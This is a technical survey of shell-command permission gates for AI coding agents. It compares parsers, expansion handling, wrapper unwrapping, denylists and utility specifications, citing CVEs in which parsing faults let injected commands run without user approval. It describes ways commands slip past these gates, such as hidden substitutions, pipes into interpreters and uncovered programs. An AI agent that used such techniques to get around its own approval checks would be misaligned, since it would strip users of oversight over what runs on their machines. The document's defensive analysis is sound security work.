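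A node allowlist cannot catch an incorrect tree made entirely of allowed nodes. Li found such a fault in tree-sitter-bash, which affected both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. For certain multi-line inputs, the parser treated a second command as an argument of the first. The tree then contained only one ordinary command, so neither product applied its deny rules to the second. Li reported the fault privately on November 22, 2026, and is withholding the exact input until a fix is available.

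### What happens when parsing fails

Unlike Codex, PraisonAI treats the whole text as one operation if its parser cannot split a command, and applies the text matching that it used before it had a parser. PraisonAI does this so that no existing rule becomes weaker, and none does. But users who write rules for the new parser may expect better protection than text matching can give, and they lose that protection on the commands that are hardest to parse. An attacker who can influence a command can try to make the parser fail.

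The harm this fallback can do depends on the rest of the policy. PraisonAI's main example denies `rm`, the command for deleting files, and allows everything that no rule denies. Under that policy, a command that the parser can't handle will probably run unless its text matches a deny rule. The fallback does much less harm under a policy that denies everything the user has not allowed.

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a small, purpose-written parser that helps decide whether an agent built with GitHub's Copilot software may run a shell command. The parser splits the text at several operators and at line breaks, skips variable assignments at the start of each part, and returns the program names without duplicates. For the running example, it returns `grep` and `sort`. The specification requires a test that adding a redirection leaves the program name unchanged, so another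 check must handle `todo.txt`.

If this parser finds no program name, the gate must deny the command unless a rule names that exact command in full. The parser must also accept unbalanced quotation marks without raising an error, so it can return an ordinary program name for text it parsed only partly, without warning the gate. This is often harmless because Bash would normally reject the same text. Still, a gate that has to fail closed should receive a clear signal when parsing fails, which an empty list of names does not quite provide. GitHub warns developers that the parser is not a sandbox and that its output does not prove a command safe.

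### Parsing faults in published advisories

Many published faults in command gates come from the parser. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one in Claude Code's handling of `echo`, a command that normally just prints text. The parsing error let an untrusted command run without the usual confirmation prompt. To exploit it reliably, an attacker first had to get text into the model's context. Anthropic fixed the fault, also known as CVE-2025-54795, in version 1.0.20 and later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

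A fault in Mistral Vibe shows that even a correct tree may not be enough. According to *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an October 2026 advisory described how an attacker could hide a command in the quoted value of a variable. Tree-sitter-bash correctly treated the quoted text as data, but Bash could then turn it into a command during expansion. The gate had checked only a harmless command later in the line. Mistral had fixed the fault, CVE-2026-109429, a month earlier in version 2.25.4. Codex's plain-word subset would not have split such a line, because it excludes assignments and variables.

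Roo Code's advisories show what can happen when developers repair a parser one construct at a time:

- In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described two constructs that Roo Code did not handle. One was the single ampersand, which runs a command in the background, and the other was process substitution, which lets a program read another program's output as a file. The fault affected versions before 3.25.5.
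- NVD's *CVE-2025-58370 Detail*, from the United States' vulnerability database, covers mistakes in how Roo Code parsed variables. Version 3.26.0 repaired them.
- In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) described a fault in the order of processing. Roo Code replaced some expansions with placeholders before it searched for embedded commands, so the search missed any command inside them.
- In September, Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* (2026) reported that one of Bash's operators was missing from the parser's list.
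- VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* concerns a disagreement over where a comment begins. The gate ignored text as a comment that Bash went on to run. VulnCheck classifies the fault as an "interpretation conflict", another name for a parser differential.
- In October, Cornelißen reported that a text pattern meant to remove harmless redirections before the check also matched a different construct. The gate then checked a command that Bash would parse in another way. This fault is CVE-2026-110202.

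The first two entries led to fixes, but the other four remain unfixed because Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026 and version 3.54.0 was the last release. Cornelißen advises remaining Roo Code users to switch to another agent.

These entries suggest two repairs that would cover more than one construct. A gate should parse the command first and then simplify the resulting tree, because the placeholder and redirection faults arose when Roo Code altered the text before it had a reliable structure. A gate should also refuse anything it does not recognize, which would address the missing operator and the other unsupported constructs. Neither repair would necessarily have caught the mismatch in how comments were parsed, because the gate's parser had a rule for comments but applied it in the wrong place. Fixing that mismatch requires a better parser or a gate that never passes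 the original text to a shell.

### Does strict parsing cause too many prompts?

The usual objection to a strict subset is that agents don't write such plain commands. Hurd (2026) notes in *Agent IDE*, a project that builds on Codex's code, that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". Every script outside the subset may prompt the user for approval, and a user who approves dozens of harmless scripts will probably stop reading them carefully.

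Li's measurements partly support this objection. Codex escalated 37 of 161 harmless read-only commands, or 23%, while Roo Code escalated only four. But looser gates also approved more commands they should have stopped. Among the gates running the same policy, every one that escalated fewer than 4% of the harmless commands also allowed at least 12 of 316 commands that did more than read.

A gate that relies on text rules can also prompt users needlessly because it parses too little of the command. The documentation of runok 0.2.0, an open-source permission tool for agents, gives two examples from Claude Code. In one, the model put a comment on the line above a `git log` command. The command no longer matched the user's allow rule, and Claude Code warned that the line break might separate several commands. In the other, the model joined `git log`, `echo` and `git status` with `&&`, and a pair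 of quotation marks triggered a warning. A parser can discard the comment and split the joined commands so that each is checked separately. runok competes with Claude Code's built-in rules, and its examples don't show how often such prompts occur.

A gate can also reduce prompts by parsing more of the language accurately. ShellPlan supports redirections and many expansions that Codex does not split, and it escalated only 12 of the same 161 harmless commands (7%), while allowing none of the 316 others. Li designed both the gate and the test, so ShellPlan may do worse on other collections of commands. In recordings of another agent, OpenHands, every command began with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support, so it escalated all of them. One unsupported construct can make a gate useless for a particular agent, though adding support may be fairly simple.

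Line breaks are a harder case. A prompt for every line break is annoying when the first line is only a comment, but the fault Li found in tree-sitter-bash occurs only in input with more than one line. Until that fault is fixed, it makes sense for a gate that relies on the parser to keep stopping multi-line input.

Capable models seem to recover well when a gate refuses a command. Li gave ten models tasks whose prompts asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and ShellPlan escalated the first command in all 40 runs. No person was available to approve the commands, but the six frontier models still finished 20 of their 24 tasks by rewriting the command or using another tool. The four smaller models finished only five of their 16.

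## Handling variables, substitutions and wrapper commands

A gate can build a correct syntax tree and still not know what will run. Here is the running example with variables in place of the directory and the file name:

```
grep -rn "TODO" "$DIR" | sort > "$OUT"
```

The tree has the same shape as before, with a redirection under `sort`. But it contains the names `DIR` and `OUT` instead of their values, so the text is the same whether the command overwrites `todo.txt` or the user's shell settings.

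Wildcards and embedded commands (`$(...)`) leave similar gaps. The worst case is a command that downloads or decodes a script and passes it to a shell. The tree shows that a shell will start, but the script doesn't exist yet.

### The exact rules of expansion

*Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents Smoosh, a formal definition of the POSIX shell that also works as a shell. On three test suites, Smoosh followed the standard more closely than seven other shells, including Bash, dash and Zsh.

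Expansion runs in stages, from replacing variables to removing quotation marks, and several details of those stages matter to a gate:

- **Wildcards:** Smoosh's syntax tree has no node for `*`, because the shell looks for wildcards in the words that earlier stages produce. A variable's value can therefore contain a wildcard that appears nowhere in the command.
- **Quotation marks:** If `x` holds `a b`, then `ls $x` looks for two files and `ls "$x"` looks for one.
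- **Embedded commands:** The shell starts a copy of itself to run the embedded command, reads all its output, waits for it to finish and drops the final line breaks. Unless quotation marks surround the result, it then goes through splitting and wildcard matching.
- **Side effects:** One form of variable reference gives the variable a default value if it has none, and arithmetic can also change variables. Expanding a word twice may therefore give two different results.
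- **Order:** In a simple command, the shell expands the arguments first, then the redirections, then the assignments. In `DIR=src grep -rn "TODO" $DIR`, it looks up `DIR` before the assignment takes effect. If `DIR` had no value before, `grep` receives no directory at all, although the text seems to give it `src`.

The standard leaves some behavior open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of the word "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined", and shells differ. For instance, when a command has assignments and redirections but no program, Smoosh processes the redirections first, while Bash processes the assignments first. Mistakes about expansion can do damage even without an attacker. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script from the game service Steam that wiped users' hard drives because of such a mistake.

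### A field-splitting fault in Claude Code

In CARE, Liu and colleagues discuss CVE-2025-66032, a Claude Code fault caused by errors in parsing short options and `IFS`, the variable that determines where the shell splits fields. Because a command can change `IFS`, the number of arguments a program receives can depend on a value that is not in the parse tree.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in a software vulnerability database, describes a fault that could let an attacker run arbitrary code. The fault has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affected all versions before 1.0.93, which fixed it. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported it. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared on December 3, 2025.

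### Why no gate can predict every script

The shell has loops, variables and arithmetic, which make it a full programming language. This limits how well any gate can predict what a script will do without running it.

Suppose a checker $D$ could always tell whether a script will create the file `todo.txt`. Take any program $P$ that doesn't create this file itself, and write a script that runs $P$ and then creates the file. The script creates the file only if $P$ eventually finishes, so:

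$$D(P \,\texttt{; touch todo.txt}) = \text{yes} \iff P \text{ finishes}$$

The checker could then determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so $D$ cannot exist. The same argument applies to deleting a file, opening a connection or any other effect that a gate might have to rule out.

Greenberg and Blatt met this limit in practice when they built a tool that traces a script through a simulated computer. The tool's web version stops after a fixed number of steps because a script might never end. The simulation also cannot run external programs, which make up most of an agent's commands.

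A gate can still be useful because it only needs to be right when it returns *allow*, and can escalate any command it can't analyze. The simplest way to do this is to accept only a small part of the shell language, as OpenAI does with Codex's plain-word subset. Without loops or variables, the text contains every program name and argument that the shell can use. Some of the commands may not run, since `&&` runs a command only if the one before it succeeds, but the gate has checked them all.

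Even in this subset, the text of a command does not fully determine which file runs or what the program does. The shell has to find the file that a name such as `git` refers to, and the result depends on the machine's settings. *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026) describes a setting that lists the full paths where a program may be. With this setting, a rule for `git` applies to a command that gives a full path only if that path is on the list. The command `npm test` is two plain words, but it runs whatever code the project defines as its tests, and Turing's limit applies to that code.

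A gate that accepts more than plain words can rewrite the command into a more stable form, escalate commands with unknown values, or perform the expansion itself.

### Rewriting the command

CARE rewrites. Liu and colleagues write its normalizer as an operator $\mathcal{N}$ that turns a command $c$ into a form for checking:

$$\hat{c} = \mathcal{N}(c)$$

The operator is deterministic and makes only one pass, with limits on how much it will decode. It can resolve a variable when the command itself supplies the value, but not when the value comes from an earlier command, a file or a program's output. For example, this kind of rewriting can turn `d=src; grep -rn "TODO" "$d"` into a search of `src`.

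Each group of rewrites is idempotent (applying it a second time changes nothing), but the whole series may not be, because decoding at a late step could reveal a wrapper that an earlier step would have removed. A gate could run its normalizer a second time, as Handley and colleagues did with theirs, and escalate any command that changes again.

When CARE allows a command, the shell receives the original version, so a mistaken rewrite could let a harmful command through by making it look harmless. CARE also keeps the original tokens, so its rules may still catch such a command. Rewriting therefore seems better suited to finding reasons to refuse a command than to proving that one is safe. In a test on 250 disguised dangerous commands, CARE's static rules caught 98% of those hidden in wrappers and 84% of those hidden by escapes or encoding.

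### Escalating what the gate cannot know

Another response is to recognize that a value is missing and ask. Claude Code's prompt for commands that set `IFS` is a narrow case of this. Continue, an open-source agent that works in code editors and at the command line, applies the idea much more widely. The security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven open-source agents in June 2026 and recommended Continue's evaluator as a model for the others. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* describes five steps:

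1. **Split the command into tokens.** Continue removes quotation marks at this point, so different quoting of the same word no longer matters. Adversa AI identifies the tokenizer as the library shell-quote, while Li describes the parser in a later version as hand-written.
2. **Look for variables.** If any token contains a variable or is an empty string, Continue asks for approval, whatever the program is.
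3. **Check embedded commands.** Continue extracts each one and runs it through the same evaluator. The verdict on the whole command can't be more permissive than the verdict on any part.
4. **Check where pipes lead.** If a pipeline passes data to a shell or another interpreter, such as Python or Node, Continue asks for approval.
5. **Compare the command with a list of destructive forms.** Continue refuses anything on this list, even if the user has allowed the program.

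The rule in the third step is useful in any gate. If *allow* is the least strict verdict, *ask* the next and *deny* the strictest, then the verdict $v$ on a command $c$ with embedded commands $c_1$ to $c_n$ is:

$$v(c) = \max\big(v_{\text{outer}}(c),\; v(c_1),\; \ldots,\; v(c_n)\big)$$

Here $v_{\text{outer}}$ is the verdict on the outer command alone. A harmless outer command can't make an embedded one more acceptable.

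Adversa AI tested Continue's evaluator with 21 disguised commands, and it let none of them run without approval. But according to the survey, the evaluator could miss a command embedded in a quoted argument, and it didn't recognize most of the options that make an ordinary program destructive. A full syntax tree would help catch these embedded commands because it has a separate node for a command inside a quoted string.

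In Li's tests, which were later and larger than Adversa AI's, Continue allowed between 2.5% and 6.1% of the cases across four collections of attack commands. That is far better than most of the agents Li tested, but a sound gate would have allowed none, so the results don't support Adversa AI's description of Continue's design as sound.

An escalation also protects the user only if someone answers it. In its normal mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands in Adversa AI's live test. The command-line program's automatic mode discards *ask* verdicts and runs the commands, so 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only refusals stopped the other six. A gate for unattended use should turn *ask* into *deny*. Continue's maintainers have since archived the project, so developers can borrow the design but shouldn't expect fixes to the original.

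### Expanding the words inside the gate

A gate can also work out the missing values itself. It would process a command in these steps:

1. Check the tree, and escalate any construct that the gate doesn't support.
2. Check each embedded command, run it if the policy allows it, and collect the output.
3. Expand the words once, in the order that the shell would use.
4. Check the finished argv and the redirection targets against the policy.
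5. Start the program with that argv.

The second check, in step 4, is necessary because expansion can change what an argument means. A value or file name that begins with a hyphen may become an option, and an unquoted value that contains a space may become two arguments. The last step is just as important because if the gate passed the original text to a shell, the shell would expand it again and might get a different result if the time, files or variables had changed. Li's ShellPlan follows this approach and never passes the text to a shell.

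One drawback is that the gate may have to stop a chain of commands halfway. If the commands are joined by `&&`, the gate can't expand the second until the first has run, so if it blocks the second, the first has already taken effect. Checking the whole tree beforehand reduces this risk but can't remove it.

The other difficulty is getting expansion right. Smoosh's two central functions come to 1,034 lines of code, and while writing Smoosh, Greenberg and Blatt found bugs in Bash, dash, yash and OSH. A gate that reimplements expansion will probably have bugs too, but it can start by supporting only ordinary variables inside double quotation marks. Such a variable always becomes part of a single argument, with no splitting and no wildcards. That would be enough for the gate to handle the example at the start of this section and check the actual directory and file name.

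### Unwrapping commands that run other commands

To find the program inside a wrapper command, a gate needs to know the wrapper's own arguments:

| Command | What the gate does | Command left to check |
|---|---|---|
| `env LANG=C sort names.txt` | Records the assignment `LANG=C` | `sort names.txt` |
| `timeout -k 5 30 npm test` | Skips the option `-k` with its value, then the time limit | `npm test` |
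| `xargs wc -l` | Marks the list of arguments as incomplete | `wc -l` and words that arrive later |
| `bash -c 'grep -rn TODO src'` | Parses the script as a new command | `grep -rn TODO src` |

The `timeout` example shows why guessing is risky. A gate without a rule that `-k` takes a value would parse `5` as the time limit and `30` as the program name.

Wrappers can contain other wrappers, so the gate has to repeat the process:

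```
check(command, depth):
    if depth > 4:
        return ask
    if command is not a known wrapper or shell:
        return policy(command)
    if any of its options are unfamiliar:
        return ask
    inner = the command or commands inside it
    if the gate cannot determine inner from the text:
        return ask
    return the strictest of policy(command)
           and check(each inner command, depth + 1)
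```

The limit of four is an example. A limit keeps the checking time low, and ordinary work rarely needs several nested wrappers. The recursion would end even without one, because each inner command is shorter than the one around it. Taking the strictest verdict matters for a wrapper such as `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights, because a policy may allow the inner program but require a person to approve the extra rights.

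Nested shells need particular care with quotation marks. In an ordinary command, the shell finds the operators before it expands variables, so a `|` inside a variable's value is treated as an ordinary character. But if the script passed to `bash -c` is in double quotation marks and contains a variable, the outer shell inserts the value before the inner shell parses the script, so a `|` in the value acts as an operator. The gate should escalate such a script unless it performs the outer expansion itself and parses the resulting text.

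An `xargs` command specifies which program will run but not all its arguments, because `xargs` reads the rest from its input. Gates differ in how they handle this. *runok 0.2.0* unwraps `xargs`, `sudo` and `bash -c` recursively and applies its rules to the command inside. ShellPlan unwraps `env` and `timeout` but escalates `xargs`. According to *Rule grammar*, a set of third-party notes on Claude Code, the agent removes `xargs` before matching a rule only if `xargs` has no options. It also removes `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`, which change how a program runs but not which program runs. The safest general rule is to allow `xargs` only with programs that the policy would allow with any arguments.

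CARE's normalizer unwraps scripts for Bash, Zsh, dash and BusyBox, but its canonical form evidently still depended on the wrapper. Liu and colleagues took 65 dangerous commands written for Bash and wrapped them for each of the other three shells. For each shell, seven verdicts differed from those on the Bash versions. Some differences between shells are real, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of these changes to disagreement over how to group the arguments of a few similar commands.

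The same test raises a doubt about whether CARE fails closed when it can't parse a command. It refuses such a command only if the text contains a high-risk word. Liu and colleagues describe the 11% of Bash versions that failed to parse as refusals, but CARE detected only 89% of the Bash versions, which suggests that the parse failures were misses. Escalating every parse failure would remove this doubt.

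### Interpreters that receive a script through a pipe

Many installation guides tell users to download a script and pipe it straight into a shell. A gate that checks each program separately finds only a download tool and a shell, both common in development work. But the command's effect depends on the script, which the gate can't read because it hasn't been downloaded yet. The same problem arises when a command decodes a script and pipes the result into an interpreter.

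All three gates treat this combination as a warning sign in itself. Continue asks for approval, ShellPlan escalates all interpreters, and CARE gives a pipe into an interpreter the highest score on its scale for risky structure.

Escalating the command is more useful if the reviewer can see the script. The agent can save the download to a file, let a person or a second checker read it, and then run that same file. If the agent downloaded the script again after the review, the server could send a different one that nobody has checked.

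The rule stops some harmless work. For example, developers often pipe data into Python to make it easier to read. Telling this apart from piping in a program to run requires knowledge of Python's options.

### What each response costs

Three gates give a rough idea of how often each response stops harmless commands:

| Response | Gate | Harmless commands stopped | Read-only steps stopped in recorded agent runs |
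|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | CARE | 0.91% of 329 with a model as second judge, 1.82% without | Not tested |
| Escalate | Continue | 18 of 161 (11%) | 384 of 564 (68%) |
| Expand and check again | ShellPlan | 12 of 161 (7%) | 221 of 564 (39%) |

CARE's figures aren't directly comparable with those for Continue and ShellPlan. CARE looks for signs of danger and allows a command when it finds too few, while Li tested the other two on how readily they allowed read-only commands. In the test that produced CARE's low rate, it also caught only 76% of the dangerous commands. It stopped between 8% and 16% of the commands in three other harmless samples, which Liu and colleagues drew from a pool where almost a third of the commands deliberately contained alarming words. All these rates describe the whole checker, and the published tests don't measure the normalizer's effect separately.

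Adversa AI reports that a developer using Continue confirms several harmless commands per session, though it didn't measure a rate. References to the home directory or the current directory trigger the check for variables, as do many other routine parts of shell scripts. Adversa AI says this friction is why the automatic mode that ignores the prompts exists.

Most of ShellPlan's 221 stopped steps were unrelated to expansion. The unsupported command `cd` accounted for 130, and `nl`, a line-numbering program missing from the policy, accounted for another 68.

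Supporting expansion may also save fewer prompts than expected. ShellPlan stopped far fewer of the 161 harmless commands than Codex did, but on 456 read-only steps from agents fixing real bugs, ShellPlan allowed 75.2% and Codex 73.0%. The two gates differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expansion. Still, a developer building a gate for a coding agent could reasonably start by supporting only plain words, log what the gate escalates, and add quoted variables only if they cause many of the prompts.

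## Checking what each program does with its arguments

After a gate has split a command where the shell splits it, filled in the variables and removed the wrappers, it has the exact argv that the program will receive. It still has to predict what the program will do with those arguments.

The program `uniq` drops repeated lines from a text and can write to a file, although it looks like a program that only reads. `uniq names.txt` prints its result, while `uniq names.txt short.txt` writes the result to `short.txt`. GNU's *uniq invocation* explains that the program treats a second operand (an argument that is neither an option nor an option's value) as the name of its output file. The shell passes both names to `uniq` as ordinary words, so the gate finds no redirection to check, even though it splits the command into the same words as the shell.

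The `-o` option of `sort` writes the output to a file, as a redirection does. If the running example ended in `sort -o todo.txt` instead of `sort > todo.txt`, it would produce the same file, but the record for `sort` would have an empty list of redirections. `sort` can also start other programs, because Haertel and Eggert's manual page *sort(1)* (2026) lists an option for choosing a program to compress temporary files.

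A rule that checks only a program's name doesn't check what the program will do with its arguments. A policy can either list the harmful uses and refuse them, or list the harmless uses and escalate everything else.

### Why denylists leave gaps

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, studied the first approach. They define an operation by the state it leaves behind, such as a file that no longer exists. A denylist is fragile if it blocks one way of performing an operation but not another. Write $x \vdash o$ if command $x$ performs operation $o$ on a given machine, and $x \triangleleft L$ if denylist $L$ blocks $x$. The list blocks $o$ incompletely when:

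$$\exists x\,(x \vdash o \,\land\, x \triangleleft L) \quad\text{and}\quad \exists y\,(y \vdash o \,\land\, \lnot(y \triangleleft L))$$

The first condition leaves out operations that the list's author never tried to prevent.

One open-source project, for example, had six rules to stop an agent from printing its `.env` files, which often contain passwords and keys. The rules covered `cat`, `grep` and four other common programs for viewing text, but not programs for copying and comparing files, which can also print a file's contents.

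This problem remains even if the gate matches every rule correctly. Chen and Lin excluded faults in the gate, so their results don't depend on parsing mistakes. A canonical form doesn't help, because two programs that print the same file still have different argvs.

To measure the problem, Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve, which works in three stages:

1. **Propose:** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a program's documentation. It suggests arguments that might make the program perform one of seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions or changing ownership.
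2. **Run:** ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox and checks the result. To test reading, it puts a random token in a file and looks for that token in the program's output. To test deletion, it checks that the file is gone.
3. **Repair:** If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can revise its suggestion, up to five times.

ShellSieve does this for the programs that a denylist names and for those installed on a standard Debian system. It then looks for programs that perform a blocked operation but aren't on the denylist. The sandbox check keeps the model's wrong suggestions from inflating the count. The tool can still miss programs that the model never suggested, so the results are lower bounds.

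Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. Well-known projects sometimes had lower rates, but even among the 11 with at least 1,000 stars, the rate was above 44% for every operation.

These figures depend on the study's inference about what each list's author wanted to prevent, which it bases on what the list blocks. Someone who denies `rm` only to stop a careless model from using the usual deletion command may not mind that other programs can delete files, yet the study counts that list as fragile. The results are therefore stronger evidence about attackers, who can choose any program, than about accidents.

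The researchers tested three explanations for the gaps. They found support for two:

- **Authors don't know the programs.** For six of the seven operations, less widely used programs were more likely to get past the lists. Popularity made almost no difference for deletion.
- **Authors leave versatile programs off the list because they are useful.** Programs that could perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one.

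The second result is weaker than it looks, because a program that performs more operations has more chances to get past a list, whether or not anyone omitted it on purpose. The data show which programs get through, but not why the lists' writers left them out.

The evidence contradicted the third explanation, that people who write the lists overlook abilities hidden behind a program's apparent purpose. Among programs whose short community-written help page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. The missing programs are mostly well documented, but there are many of them. A list that tries to stop file reading needs 217 more commands on average, compared with 54 for deletion and three for changing permissions. Closing the gaps in every operation that a list already blocks would take 180 more commands on average and as many as 603.

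Such a list is hard to maintain because each newly installed package may add a program that belongs on it. A complete list would also forbid many tools that the agent needs for ordinary work. Even professionally maintained lists can have gaps. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and the user's allow rules can't approve these programs without a further check. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted a standard text-processing language that can start a shell, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

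An author can instead deny particular arguments, but this has similar problems. Mistral Vibe has 15 handwritten guards for individual programs, yet it allowed 20 of the 55 cases in which Li used a seemingly harmless program to write a file or start another program. Anthropic warns that rules about a command's arguments are fragile, because an extra option before a web address is enough to stop a pattern from matching.

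Codex compares rules with a command's argv rather than its text, but the order of the arguments still matters. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't match a command that has another option between `pr` and `view`. This is harmless for an allow rule, because the user only gets an extra prompt, but a rule that forbids something can miss a command it should block. Rule authors can attach examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rules, which catches the mistakes the author thought to test for.

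### Allowing a program by name

An allowlist of program names avoids the endless search for dangerous programs, but it can approve too much of what each listed program does. Three advisories for Claude Code concern commands that the agent ran without asking:

- **CVE-2025-55284:** GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes a default list of safe commands that was too broad. An attacker could have the agent read a file and send its contents over the network. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.
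- **CVE-2025-58764:** GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025) concerns `rg`, a fast search tool. An error in command parsing let an untrusted command run. Version 1.0.105 fixed it.
- **CVE-2026-24887:** GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Command Injection in find Command Bypasses User Approval Prompt* (2026) describes a similar parsing error involving `find`, which searches for files by name, age and other properties. According to the security company Mondoo, version 2.0.72 fixed it.

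As with the earlier Claude Code faults, reliably exploiting any of these required a prompt injection. The first fault was in the policy itself, so better parsing alone would not have prevented it. The other two were parsing errors, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether the gate incorrectly parsed the shell's syntax or the program's options. Either mistake is serious because both `rg` and `find` have options that run other programs.

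Claude Code now distinguishes between uses of the same program. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general rule allowing `find` does not approve a search that also runs commands, deletes files or writes files. The user has to approve each such command or write a rule that matches its exact text. Claude Code also asks before running `file`, which identifies file types, if the options make it open additional files, and before running `ps` if it could print other programs' environment variables.

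### Writing a utility specification

A utility specification lists every permitted use of a program in advance. Here are simple ones for `uniq` and `sort`:

```
uniq
  options without a value:  -c -d -i -u
  options with a value:     -f -s -w
  operands:                 at most one, a file to read

sort
  options without a value:  -b -f -n -r -u
  options with a value:     -k -t
  operands:                 any number, files to read
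```

The gate approves a command only if every argument fits. It escalates any option that isn't listed, so it needs no rule against `sort -o` or against a dangerous option that a later version of `sort` might add. As with a node allowlist, leaving out a harmless entry only causes an unnecessary prompt.

To check `sort -rnk2 names.txt`, the gate has to parse the arguments as `sort` would. The word `-rnk2` bundles three options, `-r`, `-n` and `-k`. Only `-k` takes a value, which is the rest of the word, `2`. The remaining argument, `names.txt`, is a file to read.

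Searching the word for particular letters would not be enough to identify its options. In `sort -tn names.txt`, the `n` is the value of `-t`, the option that sets the character between columns. It does not request numerical order. The POSIX standard's rule on bundling options once failed to mention groups that include an option with a value. Clare pointed this out in *Omission in syntax guideline 5*, and the standards body accepted the correction.

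GNU's *Argument Syntax* explains that users can also shorten a long option's name as long as the result is unambiguous, and can put options after operands. A gate that stops looking for options at the first file name would miss any that come after it. Abbreviations are risky because a new version of the program may add an option that changes which ones are unambiguous. Mistakes with abbreviated options contributed to CVE-2025-66032, the Claude Code fault that also involved field splitting. A gate can avoid such mistakes by accepting only full option names.

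Sometimes the gate can't tell from the argv alone whether a word is an option. On some older systems, `+10` makes `uniq` skip ten characters of each line, and a file name after it is the input. Elsewhere, `+10` is itself the name of the input file, and a file name after it is the output. An environment variable can switch between the two. The Open Group's *uniq* no longer includes the older form in the standard, but notes that some implementations may still accept it. The gate should escalate such a command. The model can then write `-s 10` instead, as GNU recommends.

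### The specifications in ShellPlan

ShellPlan has specifications for 20 utilities, including `cat`, `grep`, `sort`, `find` and the read-only parts of `git`. An earlier prototype without these specifications allowed 32 of Li's 55 utility cases, and the finished gate allowed none. The prototype's failures came from what programs do after the shell has processed the command.

For each utility, ShellPlan checks the options, their values and the number of operands. It allows `uniq` one operand and escalates the options of `sort` that name an output file or a compression program. It repeats these checks after expansion, in case a file name has become an option. Claude Code handles this risk more simply, by asking whenever an unquoted wildcard appears with a program that has options that can write files or run commands.

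A command can also change how a program behaves by setting environment variables before the program's name. Some programs take the name of a log file or configuration file from a variable, so a command that looks harmless may write somewhere unexpected. ShellPlan permits only variables for language, time zone and display settings.

Some arguments are small programs. `sed`, for example, edits text according to a script, and its scripting language includes commands that write files and start other programs. Li avoided writing a parser for this language by having ShellPlan first run the script on empty input in `sed`'s built-in sandbox mode, which rejects those commands. If `sed` accepts the script, ShellPlan uses the same mode for the real run. ClamAV likewise benefited from using the application's own decompression code.

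Git is harder to check because its behavior also depends on settings stored in the project. A repository can specify programs for Git to run when it compares or filters files, so `git diff` may start a program that doesn't appear in the argv. ShellPlan first reads the settings of the repository and any nested repositories, and runs Git only if every setting is on an allowlist. Li tested all 85 concrete settings on this list with nine Git subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

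Those settings could change between the check and the run. ShellPlan therefore refuses a pipeline that runs Git alongside another command if that command redirects output to a file or its program has no specification. As a simpler precaution, Claude Code asks the user for approval when a command changes directory before running Git, because Git may run scripts stored in the new directory.

A project could contain a malicious program called `sort` that doesn't follow the specification for the real one, so ShellPlan requires every program it runs to be stored outside the project directory. Even harmless commands may write files. `git status` and `git diff` can refresh an internal index file, and `sort` may create temporary files. Li treats these writes as stated exceptions to what a specification guarantees.

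ShellPlan's specifications limit what programs write and start, but Li did not try to stop them from reading confidential files. A command that prints a password file may fit the specification for `cat`. The specification can identify which arguments are file names, but the policy still needs rules about which files the agent may read.

A parser could convert each argv into a list of effects. Both `uniq names.txt short.txt` and `sort -o short.txt names.txt` would then become "read `names.txt`, write `short.txt`", and one rule about `short.txt` would cover both. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes a gate that works broadly this way, judging actions more by their effects and targets than by program names. Its test tables include different commands with the same effect, which must get the same verdict. Program names are still hard to eliminate. The gate keeps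 a list of privileged tools, and Jing found that it left out a standard program for switching to another user's account.

### The cost of keeping specifications accurate

Someone has to write these specifications and keep them correct. Li checked 1,213 options to see whether each one takes the next word as its value. The first round found nine mismatches and the final round found none. Even one such mistake can make a gate treat an output file as an option's value. The test covers only how options divide the argv, not everything they do.

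The results apply to particular versions of the programs. Li tested GNU coreutils 9.4, the collection that includes `sort` and `uniq`, while Haertel and Eggert's manual page describes version 9.11. macOS and BSD have their own versions. A gate could tie each specification to a hash of the program file, which changes whenever the file does. It could then escalate commands that use an unfamiliar version until someone has tested that version. Jing's gate already records such a hash when a command gives a program's full path.

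Automation could reduce the work. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) derives specifications from a program's documentation and behavior. A language model first turns the manual into a structured list of options and operands. Caruca then generates many combinations of arguments and files, runs each in a sandbox and records what the program reads, writes and deletes. It builds the final specification from these recordings rather than from the model's output. For `rm` alone, it generates more than 8.7 million test configurations.

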